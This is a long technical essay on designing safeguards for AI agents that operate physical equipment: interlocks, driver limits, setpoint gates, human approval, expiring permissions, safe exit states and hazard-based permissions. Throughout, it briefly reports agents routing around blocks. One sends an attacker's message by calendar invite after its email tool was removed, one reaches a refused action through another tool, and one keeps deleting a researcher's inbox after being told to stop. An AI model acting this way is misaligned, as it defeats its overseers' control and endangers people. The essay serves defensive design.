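Limits in a device's own controller apply to commands from every source, including a script, a second app or an agent that has bypassed the gate. The robot arm described in Barrett's *WAM Safety Features and Cautions* monitors the speed of its joints even before the control software has established their positions. By default, it shows a warning when any joint turns faster than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) a second, and it has a separate threshold for a fault.

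A speed limit on each joint doesn't directly limit how fast the arm hits someone. Suppose the limit is 0.5 radians a second. If a straight arm one metre long turns at the shoulder at that rate, its tip moves at 0.5 metres a second. If an elbow halfway along turns in the same direction at the same rate, it adds 0.25, so the tip moves at 0.75 metres a second. A designer worried about impact should limit the speed of the tip too.

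Device limits also have to be wide enough for every legitimate use. An oven made for baking bread must accept 250 °C, even if the agent's household only ever uses 180 °C. A gate can restrict the agent to a narrower range and leave the full range to someone standing at the oven.

A hard-wired interlock is narrower still. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires a key-operated interlock to have a physical link between the hazard's energy source and the lock. The operator can remove the key only when the hazard is under control, and only that key opens the guard. If a heavy blade takes a minute to stop after the motor is switched off, the key should stay in place until the blade is still. An agent can't bypass the interlock by sending a command, because commands can't turn the key.

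Interlocks can create hazards of their own. A guard that stayed locked during a power cut could trap someone behind it, so Microsoft requires electrical interlocks to have a way to unlock when the power fails. The interlocks must also let people monitor the state of the lock.

Wiring can also fail. Standard Bots' *Safety*, a robot arm manual, describes external emergency stops wired in redundant pairs, so a single broken wire need not disable the stop. When a stop is triggered, the arm slows under control, then loses motor power, and its brakes engage.

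Ordinary software can imitate an interlock with a rule such as "don't start while the guard is open", but the rule relies on a stored value for the guard's position. If the network freezes while that value is "closed", someone can open the guard and the software will still let the motor start. A guard switch in the motor's power circuit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a network update.

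### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

The Model Hardware Standard puts its limits in the driver. According to Anthropic, the driver offers simple operations for reading a value, such as "get temperature", or writing one, such as "set temperature". It also makes devices discoverable over a network in a common format. Agents can use it through the Model Context Protocol, a computer's command line, or program files that chain many commands together.

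Someone who knows the equipment describes it in ordinary language, either by writing notes in the driver or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The file only informs the agent of the limits, so something else has to enforce them. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) places enforcement at the hardware interface, where the device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops work independently of the model.

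The limits depend on accurate descriptions. If a technician says an arm can lift 5 kg when it can lift only 3 kg, the file may repeat the error. An agent that conducts the interview also helps write the limits on its own commands. Someone should therefore check the limits against the manufacturer's manual before the agent moves anything.

The pilots offer a little evidence on safety. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults, including a missing sample plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the pilots by the technology company noze, reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is encouraging, but even six random trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure probability as high as 39%.

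In another pilot, at Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The system used automatic discovery to find other connected devices in the laboratory and, before acting, proposed to people that it spin the tube gently in a centrifuge. The idea was sensible, but a laboratory that rated the arm and camera for one task might not have considered that the task could also involve a centrifuge.

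Anthropic released the standard as a research preview for selected laboratories and manufacturers and plans to make it open source later. It is still developing safety evaluations with them, and the standard can't yet control hardware that lacks a programming interface. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no details on several security controls:

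- how a device establishes which agent is sending a command
- how an owner gives different agents different permissions
- how to isolate the equipment's network
- how to detect a driver that someone has altered
- what the system logs

Two days after the announcement, noze found no public specification, compliance tests or written security model. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how a driver enforces its limits or whether an agent could bypass it. At Carnegie Mellon, for example, the liquid handler takes its commands through a Windows scripting interface. An agent with broad command-line access to that computer might be able to use the interface directly, bypassing any limits in the driver.

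### Direct commands, setpoints and scripts

How much a gate has to check depends on what the agent sends. To heat a reactor with steam, an agent could move the valve directly, give a conventional controller a target temperature (a setpoint), or write a program for someone to check before use.

| | Direct command | Setpoint | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | "Open the valve to 40%" | "Hold 80 °C" | A program that heats the reactor to 80 °C over two hours |
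| If the agent's service fails | The valve stays at 40% as the temperature changes | The controller keeps adjusting the valve to hold 80 °C | The program continues |
| What needs checking | Every valve movement, against current conditions | The target and how quickly it changes | The program before use, and its commands as it runs |
| What can still go wrong | A reasonable opening becomes too large as the reaction speeds up | 80 °C is wrong for today's ingredients | Conditions change in a way the program doesn't handle |

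Direct control is the hardest to make safe, because the right valve position can change from second to second. If the agent chooses a setpoint instead, a proven controller makes the fast adjustments and the agent has more time to decide.

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, explain how a setpoint can limit the effect of a model's mistake. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the target, then

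change in the actuator command ≤ L × error in the target

Suppose a controller opens the steam valve by 2 percentage points for each degree the temperature is below the target, and a gate accepts only targets from 75 to 85 °C. If the right target is in that range, the agent's choice can be wrong by at most 10 degrees, so the valve can open at most 20 points further than it should. If the agent controlled the valve directly, the valve position could be wrong by up to 100 points.

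This argument doesn't prove that the reactor stays safe. A controller that also responds to accumulated error can open the valve further over time, and an agent that kept changing its decisions could make the temperature swing. Du and Chan present the approach as a design template and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

#### Checking a setpoint before using it

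*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing fault recovery in industrial plants between a model and a separate validator. The model suggests a recovery action, and the validator accepts it or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the model tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a conventional safety fallback takes over.

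The validator can use fixed rules or a simulation. Rules are fast, but they may accept a target that the plant can't reach. For example, a rule may permit a target of 60 °C when the cooling valve is already fully open and the reactor is still at 70 °C. A simulation would show that the temperature won't come down, but it takes longer and is only as accurate as its model of the plant.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested the process on a simulated plant that mixes liquids from several tanks. They created five faults and ran each one ten times with each of two small, older models. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. The commands switched pumps and valves on or off, so the test gives more evidence about checking proposals than about setpoints.

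GPT-4o-mini never left out a device that the recovery needed, but it sometimes switched on others. When the main pump was weakened, the model tended to turn it on even after the plan had ruled it out. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the model to the devices in the chosen plan, which a gate could do with a simple list. Recovery took 33 seconds on average with the newer model and 41 with the older one, and the plant has to stay safe by other means during that time.

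#### Letting the agent write the program and leave

QuEra used the scripted approach to recover its laser's frequency. The agent experimented on a test system and wrote a recovery program while people reviewed each step. That program now runs without the agent. It succeeded in 99.3% of 700 trials, 100 for each of seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took at most about 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert. In the five failures, the program did not report success.

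A fixed program is much easier to test than an agent, because every trial tests the same program. QuEra chose the disturbances in its 700 trials. If they had been a random sample of real disturbances, the trials would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the program falsely reports success less than 0.43% of the time. The laser also lost its frequency by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered every time. Those 43 events alone support only a claim that it fails less than about 7% of the time.

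A program can't respond to something new as the agent can. QuEra's earlier hand-written script could handle only the failures its programmers had thought of, and the agent's script covers more of them but has the same kind of limit. If an engineer replaces part of the laser, someone needs to test the program again. The driver's limits should also stay in force while the program runs, in case the reviewers missed a mistake.

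For equipment that could injure someone, a setpoint or a checked script should usually be the first choice. Direct commands are reasonable when no command the device accepts can do much harm, as with a lamp, or when a separate safeguard makes every position safe.

### Where gates fall short

A gate enforces only the rules that someone wrote. When the protein samples foamed at Genentech, the agent first tried again in the same well with different settings, which made more bubbles. A limit on pipetting speed wouldn't have prevented this, because the mistake was repeating the action at all. After the researchers explained the problem, they could write a rule against it. But if a hazard injures someone the first time it occurs, a rule written afterward is too late, so the hazard analysis has to come before the gate.

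A gate can also approve an unsafe action when its inputs are false or misleading. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their gate would open the door if someone stole the resident's phone and stood outside with it, or replayed old camera footage to make the resident seem present. It would also accept an improper permit from a compromised root agent. An agent that could edit the home's record might satisfy the gate's conditions by mistake, so it should have no write access to the values the gate checks.

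A correctly approved command can still be carried out too late. The gate puts approved commands in a queue for the agent that controls the lock. If that agent is offline for ten minutes and then works through its queue, it could unlock the door long after the resident has left. Zhan and colleagues' tests ended at the queue, so they don't show whether this would happen. The simplest remedy is to give each approval an expiry time and have the lock controller check it.

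Blocking a command can be dangerous. The door-lock gate refuses commands whenever information is missing, which protects against burglars. But if smoke fills the house, the network fails and an elderly resident can't reach the door, a firefighter outside would need another way in, such as a key. For each command, the designer should check whether refusing it leads to a safe state and, if it doesn't, provide another way to perform the action.

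#### The gate's own integrity level

If safety depends on a gate, the gate performs a safety function and needs an integrity level. Suppose an agent controls a laboratory heater that could start a fatal fire, and only the gate prevents excessive temperatures. The agent requests a dangerous temperature about once a month, and the laboratory tolerates one fire every 1,000 years.

The gate faces about twelve demands a year, so its dangerous failure rate is measured per hour. That rate must be no more than about one failure in 1,000 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

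A short program could realistically meet that requirement. The code for Zhan and colleagues' gate, including the part that compares policies, is about 160 lines long, so an assessor could read all of it. But the SIL also applies to everything the gate relies on, which in their tests included a small general-purpose computer, a message broker, a database and the program that fills in the record. For a SIL 2 function, an engineer would more likely put a few simple rules on a controller built for safety and connect the temperature sensor directly to it. Any later change to those rules would need the reviews and tests required for changing a safety function.

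Adding an independent thermal cut-out is usually cheaper. The cut-out then performs the safety function, and the gate can be ordinary software that keeps demands on the cut-out rare. If the gate stopped nine out of ten dangerous targets, those demands would fall from twelve a year to about one. An analyst could count that reduction only if the laboratory had evidence for it and kept the gate independent of the cut-out.

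## Human approval and what happens when permission is withdrawn

Fixed rules can't cover every command, so designers often make the agent ask a person first. That person may be an operator at a control panel who knows the equipment, or someone in a meeting who taps "yes" on a phone. Process engineers have long had to decide how much to rely on a person's response, and their rules can apply to both kinds of approver.

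### How much credit an operator gets

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats an operator as part of the safety system if safety depends on what the operator does. In its guidance on control systems, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly 1 in 10 times that action is needed. The lowest failure rate a company may claim is 1 in 100, and only if it has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work.

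HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator's action and the valve or switch as one function, and the credit for reducing risk belongs to that whole function. A company that claims more than a tenfold risk reduction must treat the function, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which IEC 61511 covers.

For alarms in this role, HSE passes on several conditions from an industry guide:

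- The alarm is independent of the ordinary control system.
- A written procedure gives a simple response that never varies, and the operator has trained in it.
- The alarm stands out from all others and stays visible while it is active.
- The company states how much work it expects of the operator and verifies that the operator can do it.

A typical approval request meets none of these conditions. It comes from the agent, looks like any other notification, and has no fixed right answer. Most approval requests also concern harmless commands, whereas an alarm means that something needs attention. An analyst therefore can't assume that an approver will miss only 1 dangerous command in 10.

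For some hazards, regulators don't want to depend on an operator. A policy document hosted by UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, records the regulators' conclusion that systems to prevent storage tanks from overfilling should be fully automatic, because one human error could defeat several safeguards at once.

Operators have an advantage over automatic trips because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, as the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out.

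### What an approver needs

Suppose an agent asks the owner of an oven, who is away at work, for permission to run it at 200 °C for 40 minutes. The owner can judge whether dinner should be ready at seven, but not whether someone has left a plastic chopping board inside. A picture sent directly from a camera in the oven would help, but the agent's assurance that the oven is empty would not if the agent had never checked.

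Process safety has a similar rule. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) warns in its slides that an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm is not an independent layer of protection. The operator in the reactor example lost all credit as a layer of protection for a similar reason.

The approver may also need facts about other devices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Close the bedroom vent?" sounds harmless unless the request also shows that a gas heater without a flue is running. The paper also cites research showing that an agent's eventual action can differ from the one the user approved. Each approval should therefore apply to one device, one value and a short period, and a deterministic gate can enforce these limits.

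It is easier to check whether the operator has enough time. Suppose a reactor will reach its limit 20 minutes after an alarm. The operator needs 2 minutes to notice, 5 to find the cause, 4 to walk to the valve and 1 to close it, and the contents keep heating for another 5. That leaves 3 minutes. If an agent spent 4 minutes investigating before it passed on the alarm, the operator would be too late. Process Improvement Institute (2011) adds that the operator must be physically able to do the job, and that other tasks are almost always under way when an alarm sounds.

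A person may be competent to approve some actions but not others. A homeowner can decide whether to let a visitor in, but probably can't tell whether a boiler is safe to restart. A request to restart the boiler should go to a heating engineer, even if the homeowner would answer sooner.

Finally, a refusal has to prevent the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after being told to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asks what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to reach the same result. If someone refuses a request to open a skylight, the agent might open it through a tool called "ventilate". The gate should therefore block every route to opening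 the skylight. Someone beside an oven can refuse more dependably, because the oven's own controls take priority over network commands.

### How often people approve without checking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is to include dangerous commands and measure how often people reject them.

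A blog post by Hyrax reports a test of this kind. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and an automated classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results can be converted into the risk reduction factors that process engineers use:

| Who checks | Dangerous cases missed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
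| Operator in a well-designed plant (HSE's assumption) | 10% | 10 |
| Testers, all requests | 86% | 1.2 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | About 95% | 1.05 |
| Automated classifier | 11% | 9 |

The test involved software commands, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its users can do without approval requests. The classifier's result also depends on which dangerous commands the test included. Even so, the testers performed far below the level HSE assumes, so a designer would need strong evidence before giving an approver any credit.

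Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, payments and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the participant had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

The group with standing rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Its 35 members set four rules each, chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and then approved most of what the agent asked. Of the 245 unwanted actions they faced, 148 (about 60%) went ahead, including 133 that participants had approved. The group asked to approve each action blocked 20 percentage points more, which implies that about 40% still went ahead. People might take more care with a real bank account or oven.

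Poorly written approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" doesn't show what that program contains. A request to "run the warm-up routine" on a machine would be just as uninformative.

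*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that approval requests describe the action plainly, show how easily someone could undo it, and let the person change it before approving. Another remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan, and research systems that ask only about risky actions. It found no commercial product that used the second approach.

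A gate on physical equipment can have a similar effect. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who approves every command sees one dangerous request among 999 harmless ones. If the gate settled all but ten of the commands by fixed rules, and the dangerous one was among those ten, one in ten of the requests that person saw would be dangerous.

A company that wants to count human approval as a safeguard can test its approvers by mixing in requests they should refuse, with the actuator disconnected. If the approvers refuse all of 30 independent test requests, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 such requests. The tests would have to continue, because the approvers' attention can fade.

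### Four levels of responsibility in building control

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They sorted the studies by who is responsible for the physical result:

| Level | What the model does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends an action | Decides and acts |
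| Reviewed output | Writes a program, a report or settings | Reviews them before use |
| Autonomous, low risk | Sends commands where little is at stake, such as comfort temperatures | Gives no prior approval |
| Autonomous, high risk | Sends commands that affect safety, such as emergency ventilation or boiler shutdown | Gives no prior approval |

Of the 66 studies, 62 were at the first two levels, four were at the autonomous low-risk level, and none were at the high-risk level. At least three of the four autonomous systems had run only in simulation.

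One reviewer did all the sorting. Because the review left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, it shows only that researchers have been cautious in peer-reviewed work, and companies may already have gone further.

The first two levels are only as safe as the person's check. Neubauer and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can be coherent, persuasive and wrong, and that people without expertise struggle to notice. The strongest evidence from a real building comes from an office where a model chose temperature settings over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. The review describes this system as having a human in the loop, with occupants' feedback as a safeguard. Feedback works for comfort because a slightly warm office does no harm before someone complains, but it would not protect people from a hazard that injures them at once.

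As with the care-home bath, the line between low and high risk also depends on who is in the room.

### Confirmation at a front door or a cooker

Google's and Amazon's voice assistants have asked for a spoken PIN before unlocking doors. Google has also let device makers ask for a spoken "yes" before other actions. Platforms can change these rules with a software update, so a household should check its current settings before connecting an agent.

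A PIN spoken to unlock a door shows that the speaker knows the number, but not who is standing outside. If the owner gives the PIN to an agent so that it can unlock the door for deliveries, the agent can supply the PIN when asked, without a person checking anything. The PIN should go from a person to the lock's software without passing through the agent.

A PIN is less useful for a cooker, where the danger is often something left on the hob or in the oven. The rule that someone must first enable remote operation by hand works better, because it brings a person to the appliance.

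In *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, Zhou (2026) recommends that the model propose an action, a separate policy layer then handle permissions and ask the user if necessary, and fixed checks restrict the action last, before the device carries it out. Because the fixed checks come last, a user's careless approval can't override a temperature limit.

### When "off" is not the safe state

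Permission can end while equipment is moving or heating, because the owner may cancel the task, an approval may expire, or the network may fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that the agent should pause if a person doesn't answer. Pausing is sensible when the agent is sending an email, but if it has opened a steam valve to 40%, the valve stays open while the agent waits.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers should define approved exit states in advance. An exit state is the condition that equipment must move to when the agent loses its permission. The equipment's ordinary controller should move it to that state, because the agent may be offline or may be the reason someone withdrew permission.

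| Equipment | If someone cuts the power | A better exit | What the exit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom heater | It cools safely, unless cold could harm the occupant | Off, or control by a plain thermostat | A thermostat that works without the agent |
| Robot arm with a load | The gripper may let go | Hold the load, then lower it | Power for the arm and gripper |
| Reactor that produces its own heat | The cooling pump stops | Stop the steam and ingredients, keep cooling | Back-up power and cooling water |
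| Ventilator | The patient may stop getting enough air | Keep the settings a clinician last approved, and sound an alarm | A battery and staff nearby |

HSE makes the same distinction for protective systems, between passive actions, such as removing power, and active ones, such as emergency cooling, which depend on supplies that can fail. HSE counts those supplies as part of the protective system, so if a reactor needs a back-up pump to shut down safely, the shutdown is only as dependable as the pump.

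### Permission that expires

A lease is a permission that expires unless it is renewed. Zhou describes HearthNet, a home system that uses leases to coordinate several agents. The main advantage of a lease is that it expires even if a network failure blocks any stop message.

The length of a lease is a compromise between stopping the machine quickly and tolerating short network faults. If an arm moves at 0.25 metres a second and its lease lasts 10 seconds, it can travel 2.5 metres after the last renewal. A 2-second lease reduces that to half a metre, but a 3-second network fault would then interrupt the work. A designer can use a separate stop message to halt the arm quickly and keep the lease for when that message doesn't arrive.

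The agent shouldn't be able to renew its own lease. Otherwise an agent stuck in a loop could keep its permission indefinitely. A separate program could renew the lease only while the approved task is still in progress and nobody has objected.

### A robot arm with a raised load

Suppose an arm with a suction gripper has lifted a 20 kg casting 1.5 metres above the floor when a supervisor withdraws the agent's permission. If someone cut all the power, brakes could hold the arm, but the gripper might lose suction and drop the casting. It would reach the floor in 0.55 seconds, at about 19 km/h, leaving a worker below almost no time to move.

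The arm could instead stop and keep its power on while a safety function checks that it doesn't move. According to ANSI, the 2025 American robot standard calls this "monitored standstill", replacing the term "safety-rated monitored stop". Standing still is the right first response if someone is nearby, but it is a poor state to leave the arm in because the pump may fail or someone may walk underneath.

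Lowering the casting onto a stand removes the hazard, but the arm has to move after the agent has lost permission. The arm's controller can do this with a fixed, slow routine that the agent can't alter. The right exit depends on when permission ends:

| Stage when permission ends | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Stop |
| The casting is gripped but still on the table | Stop and leave it there |
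| The casting is raised and the area is clear | Lower it slowly onto the nearest stand |
| The casting is raised and someone is in the area | Hold still and sound a horn, then lower it when the person has left |
| The casting is just above its destination and the area is clear | Finish setting it down |
| The power fails at any stage | Brakes hold the arm, and a reserve of vacuum holds the casting |

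The last row has a time limit because the vacuum leaks away. A gripper that uses springs to stay closed without power would be better, if its grip suits the casting.

Gill-Lakhowal points out that losing permission is different from an emergency. When a supervisor withdraws permission from an arm that is working normally, there is time for an orderly exit. If the arm is about to crush someone, it must stop at once. The emergency stop should cut power to the motors but not to the gripper, because dropping the casting could also injure someone. Holding the casting is therefore a separate safety function. On the ISO 13849 risk graph, a possible fatal injury with almost no chance of avoidance requires performance level (PL) d or e, depending on how often people are in the area.

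Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Random tests can miss short stages. If setting the casting down takes half a second of a 12-second cycle, 30 random tests have a 28% chance of all missing it. Engineers should therefore test each stage deliberately as well. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors, since the arm continues under the old command until then.

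### Who may restart

HSE advises that trips, which shut equipment down when it passes a safe limit, should not reset themselves without good justification. Interlocks, by contrast, block an action only while a condition lasts, so they reset themselves when it ends.

For the robot arm, lost permission should work like a trip, so the arm stays stopped until someone resets it. If the network fails and the arm lowers the casting, a worker might already be reaching in to remove the casting when the network returns. The agent may ask to resume, but someone who can see the area and knows why the arm stopped should reset it. The reset should only allow movement, and a separate command should start it.

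The controller should also delete any commands left from before the stop. The agent's old plan depends on the casting being in the gripper, but the casting may now be on a stand or on a trolley in another room. The agent should read the sensors again and make a new plan, which needs new approval if the old one did.

Waiting for a person to reset a system can be dangerous if nobody is there. A brief network fault on a winter evening shouldn't leave a bedridden person's room unheated all night, so the plain thermostat should take over immediately and only the agent's control should wait for the reset. If the heater's thermal cut-out has opened, the heater should stay off until someone has found out why. The person in bed then needs another source of heat and an alarm that brings help.

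## Matching permissions to hazard classes

Safety functions, fixed limits and approvals all cost money or time, so few people will put all of them on every device. Hazard classes can help a designer decide which commands need them. Each command gets one of five permissions:

| Permission | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Free use | Send the command with any value the device accepts |
| Use within limits | Send it if it passes fixed limits that the agent can't change |
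| Use with confirmation | Send it after a person has checked something specific |
| Advice only | Read the device's data and recommend a command for a person to give |
| No access | Nothing, because no connection could carry the command |

One device can have several permissions, since turning it off may be much safer than turning it on. Matter, a smart-home standard, allows for this. The documentation of matter.js, a software library for Matter, lists an "OffOnly" feature among the standard's on/off commands.

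### A liquid handler, step by step

Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to run a liquid handler, a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. The machine holds eight liquids, including large reservoirs of bleach and acid.

The designer should list the commands the agent can issue, including values, such as volume and speed, and sequences. Eight liquids make 28 pairs, including the acid and the bleach, which release chlorine gas when mixed. The list should describe effects rather than tool names, because a tool called "rinse" may also dispense bleach. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested agents that an attacker was trying to misdirect. In one of the 55 runs where the email tool had been removed, the agent still sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event.

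Language models may also miss dangerous sequences. Three models graded Owiredu-Ashley's runs, and none recognised any of the three in which harmful actions escalated from one step to the next. A person or an ordinary program should therefore check the 28 pairs.

**Assessors should assume the worst command arrives at the worst time.** In this example, the agent adds acid to the bleach while a technician is leaning over the machine. The assumption is not an estimate of how often the agent errs. It is realistic if an attacker might take control. Zhan and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% for attacks on commercial robots run by language models.

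In *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, Medical Device HQ questions whether analysts should always treat harm as certain. Its example is software that recommends one of five drugs, where 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. If a fault makes the software choose at random, 0.2% of patients get a drug they are allergic to. If the fault makes it choose drug A every time, 1% do. To be safe, Medical Device HQ suggests assuming the second case. That is also the better assumption for an agent, because a systematic failure can make it repeat the same wrong choice.

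**Remove every safeguard the agent can alter.** The laboratory has four:

| Safeguard | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| An instruction never to mix acid and bleach | No, because the agent may misapply it |
| A list of forbidden pairs in a file | No, because the agent can edit the file |
| A fume extractor | No, because the agent controls its fan |
| A cover with a switch in the motor's power circuit | Yes, but it protects hands and doesn't contain gas |

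IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has a similar rule. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by how badly a failure could hurt someone. MathWorks explains that the class depends on the worst hazardous situation after accounting for safeguards outside the software. According to the Johner Institute, a motor that physically can't turn too fast or a second program on its own hardware may lower the class. A program that monitors another part of the same software system reduces risk but can't lower the class. By the same reasoning, a gate shouldn't count as a safeguard if it runs on a computer where the agent can change any file.

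Under IEC 62304, unclassified software falls into class C, the strictest. A similar default would deny agents access to any unrated tool. Zhan and colleagues warn that an agent's "skill", a stored set of instructions, may draft an email one day and drive a relay the next, and that some programs now write and revise skills automatically.

The hazard rating should reflect the harm that remains after precautions. Enough chlorine could permanently damage the technician's lungs, which is S2 on the ISO 13849 risk graph. The best precaution is to keep the acid off the machine whenever the bleach is on it. If no other pair of chemicals is dangerous, the worst remaining outcomes are splashes under the cover and ruined samples, and the agent can use the machine within limits on volume and speed.

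### Choosing the permission

A designer can then choose by answering these questions in order:

1. Does the command change a safeguard, for example by raising a trip temperature or silencing an alarm? If so, the agent gets no access.
2. Could the worst remaining command injure anyone? If not, free use is enough.
3. Can limits that the agent can't change prevent the injury, alone or together with a separate safety function? If so, the agent may use the device within those limits.
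4. Would a person's check return the equipment to a use that its standard already accepts? If so, the agent may act with confirmation.
5. If none of these applies, the agent may only advise.

In question 3, a safety function counts only if it meets the level its hazard requires. A light curtain built to PL c isn't enough where the risk graph requires PL e. If the limits alone prevent the injury, they perform a safety function and must also meet the required level.

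Question 4 is narrow because people miss things. An operator is normally credited with at most a tenfold risk reduction, so an operator can't replace a safety function that needs SIL 1 or higher. But the appliance standards already accept an oven that someone starts while standing in front of it. If a person looks inside and the agent starts the oven immediately afterwards, the agent adds little risk.

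A designer who assumes that the worst command will arrive still needs a figure for how often it arrives to do a SIL calculation, and can choose a pessimistic one. For the reactor in the earlier example, one dangerous command a year requires reducing the risk by a factor of 100, which a SIL 2 shutdown function can provide.

### Eight devices

The table below is an illustration built from the standards. No standard contains it, and a real installation could get different answers.

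| Device | Safeguards the agent can't alter | Worst command that remains | Relevant class or level | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp | The lamp stays cool | Off while someone is reading | Class A | Free use |
| Room thermostat | A thermal cut-out in the heater | 32 °C all night in a baby's room | Class A | Within limits, such as 17 to 22 °C |
| Front-door lock | A handle inside and a key outside | Unlock for a stranger at night | None fits | Lock freely, unlock with confirmation |
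| Oven | Protection against overheating | 250 °C with a plastic board inside | Class B or C for protective software | Turn off freely, start with confirmation at the oven |
| Gas burner on a hob | A flame control that shuts off unburnt gas | Light the burner under a tea towel | Class C | Turn off freely, advice only on lighting |
| Laboratory liquid handler | An interlocked cover, and no liquids that react dangerously | Ruin the samples | A PL for the interlock | Within limits |
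| Industrial robot arm | A light curtain with a PL e stop function | Throw a casting past the curtain | PL e | Within limits on speed and load |
| Reactor steam valve | A relief valve and a SIL 2 shutdown function | Full steam during a fast reaction | SIL 2 | Target temperatures within limits, no access to the shutdown function |

The thermostat is in class A, but the agent doesn't get free use of it, because a safe heater can still make a room too hot for a baby. Agents therefore shouldn't get free use of a function just because it is in class A.

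Almost any device could contribute to a death in some chain of events, so when judging the worst case, the designer should consider only situations that could reasonably occur. Turning off a bedside lamp is harmless in nearly all of these situations, but turning off the only light on a staircase could cause a serious fall. The staircase light therefore needs a limit, such as a motion sensor that keeps it on while someone is there.

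The oven and the gas burner could both start a fire, but a check of the oven stays valid longer because nothing can get into a closed oven unless someone opens the door. Someone could put a tea towel beside an open flame five minutes after it was lit, so a person should light the burner and stay nearby. Rules for connected appliances already differ by device and country. iClarified reports that version 1.3 of Matter supports temperature control on cooktops where regulation allows it, and remote starts for dryers depending on local safety rules.

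The last two permissions depend on the safeguards beside them. Without the light curtain or the shutdown function, the agent could only advise.

### Whether any standard already does this

No published standard appears to map integrity levels or software classes to what an AI agent may do. The closest precedent is *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. It says that analysts can't assess software risk from severity and probability alone, because the failure probability of a software function is so hard to determine. They combine severity with how much control the software has:

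| What the software can do | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act with no chance for anything to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Act, but leave time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issue commands that something else must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Inform an operator who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
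| Nothing that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index number determines how much safety checking developers must do. Index 1 requires them to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, index 3 also drops the design analysis, and index 4 requires only safety tests. Index 5 requires no safety work.

The table could also be used in reverse, to work out how much control an agent may have from the index its model can meet. It is hard to see how a language model could meet index 1, because nobody can check its behaviour line by line. If it can't, the top two rows would be ruled out wherever an accident could kill. The agent could then issue only commands that need something else to complete them, such as a person's confirmation.

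This would be stricter than the permissions above for the robot arm and the steam valve, partly because the second row is defined to include safeguards that only partly prevent an accident. If software hasn't had the required checks, the programme manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of a high risk, but the standard doesn't ban the software.

TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, doesn't relate its usage levels to SILs or software classes. It also lists no adequate methods for class III technology at level C. If language models are in that class, there is no recognised method for assuring an agent that controls a steam valve. The decision procedure doesn't need one because it doesn't assume the model is reliable.

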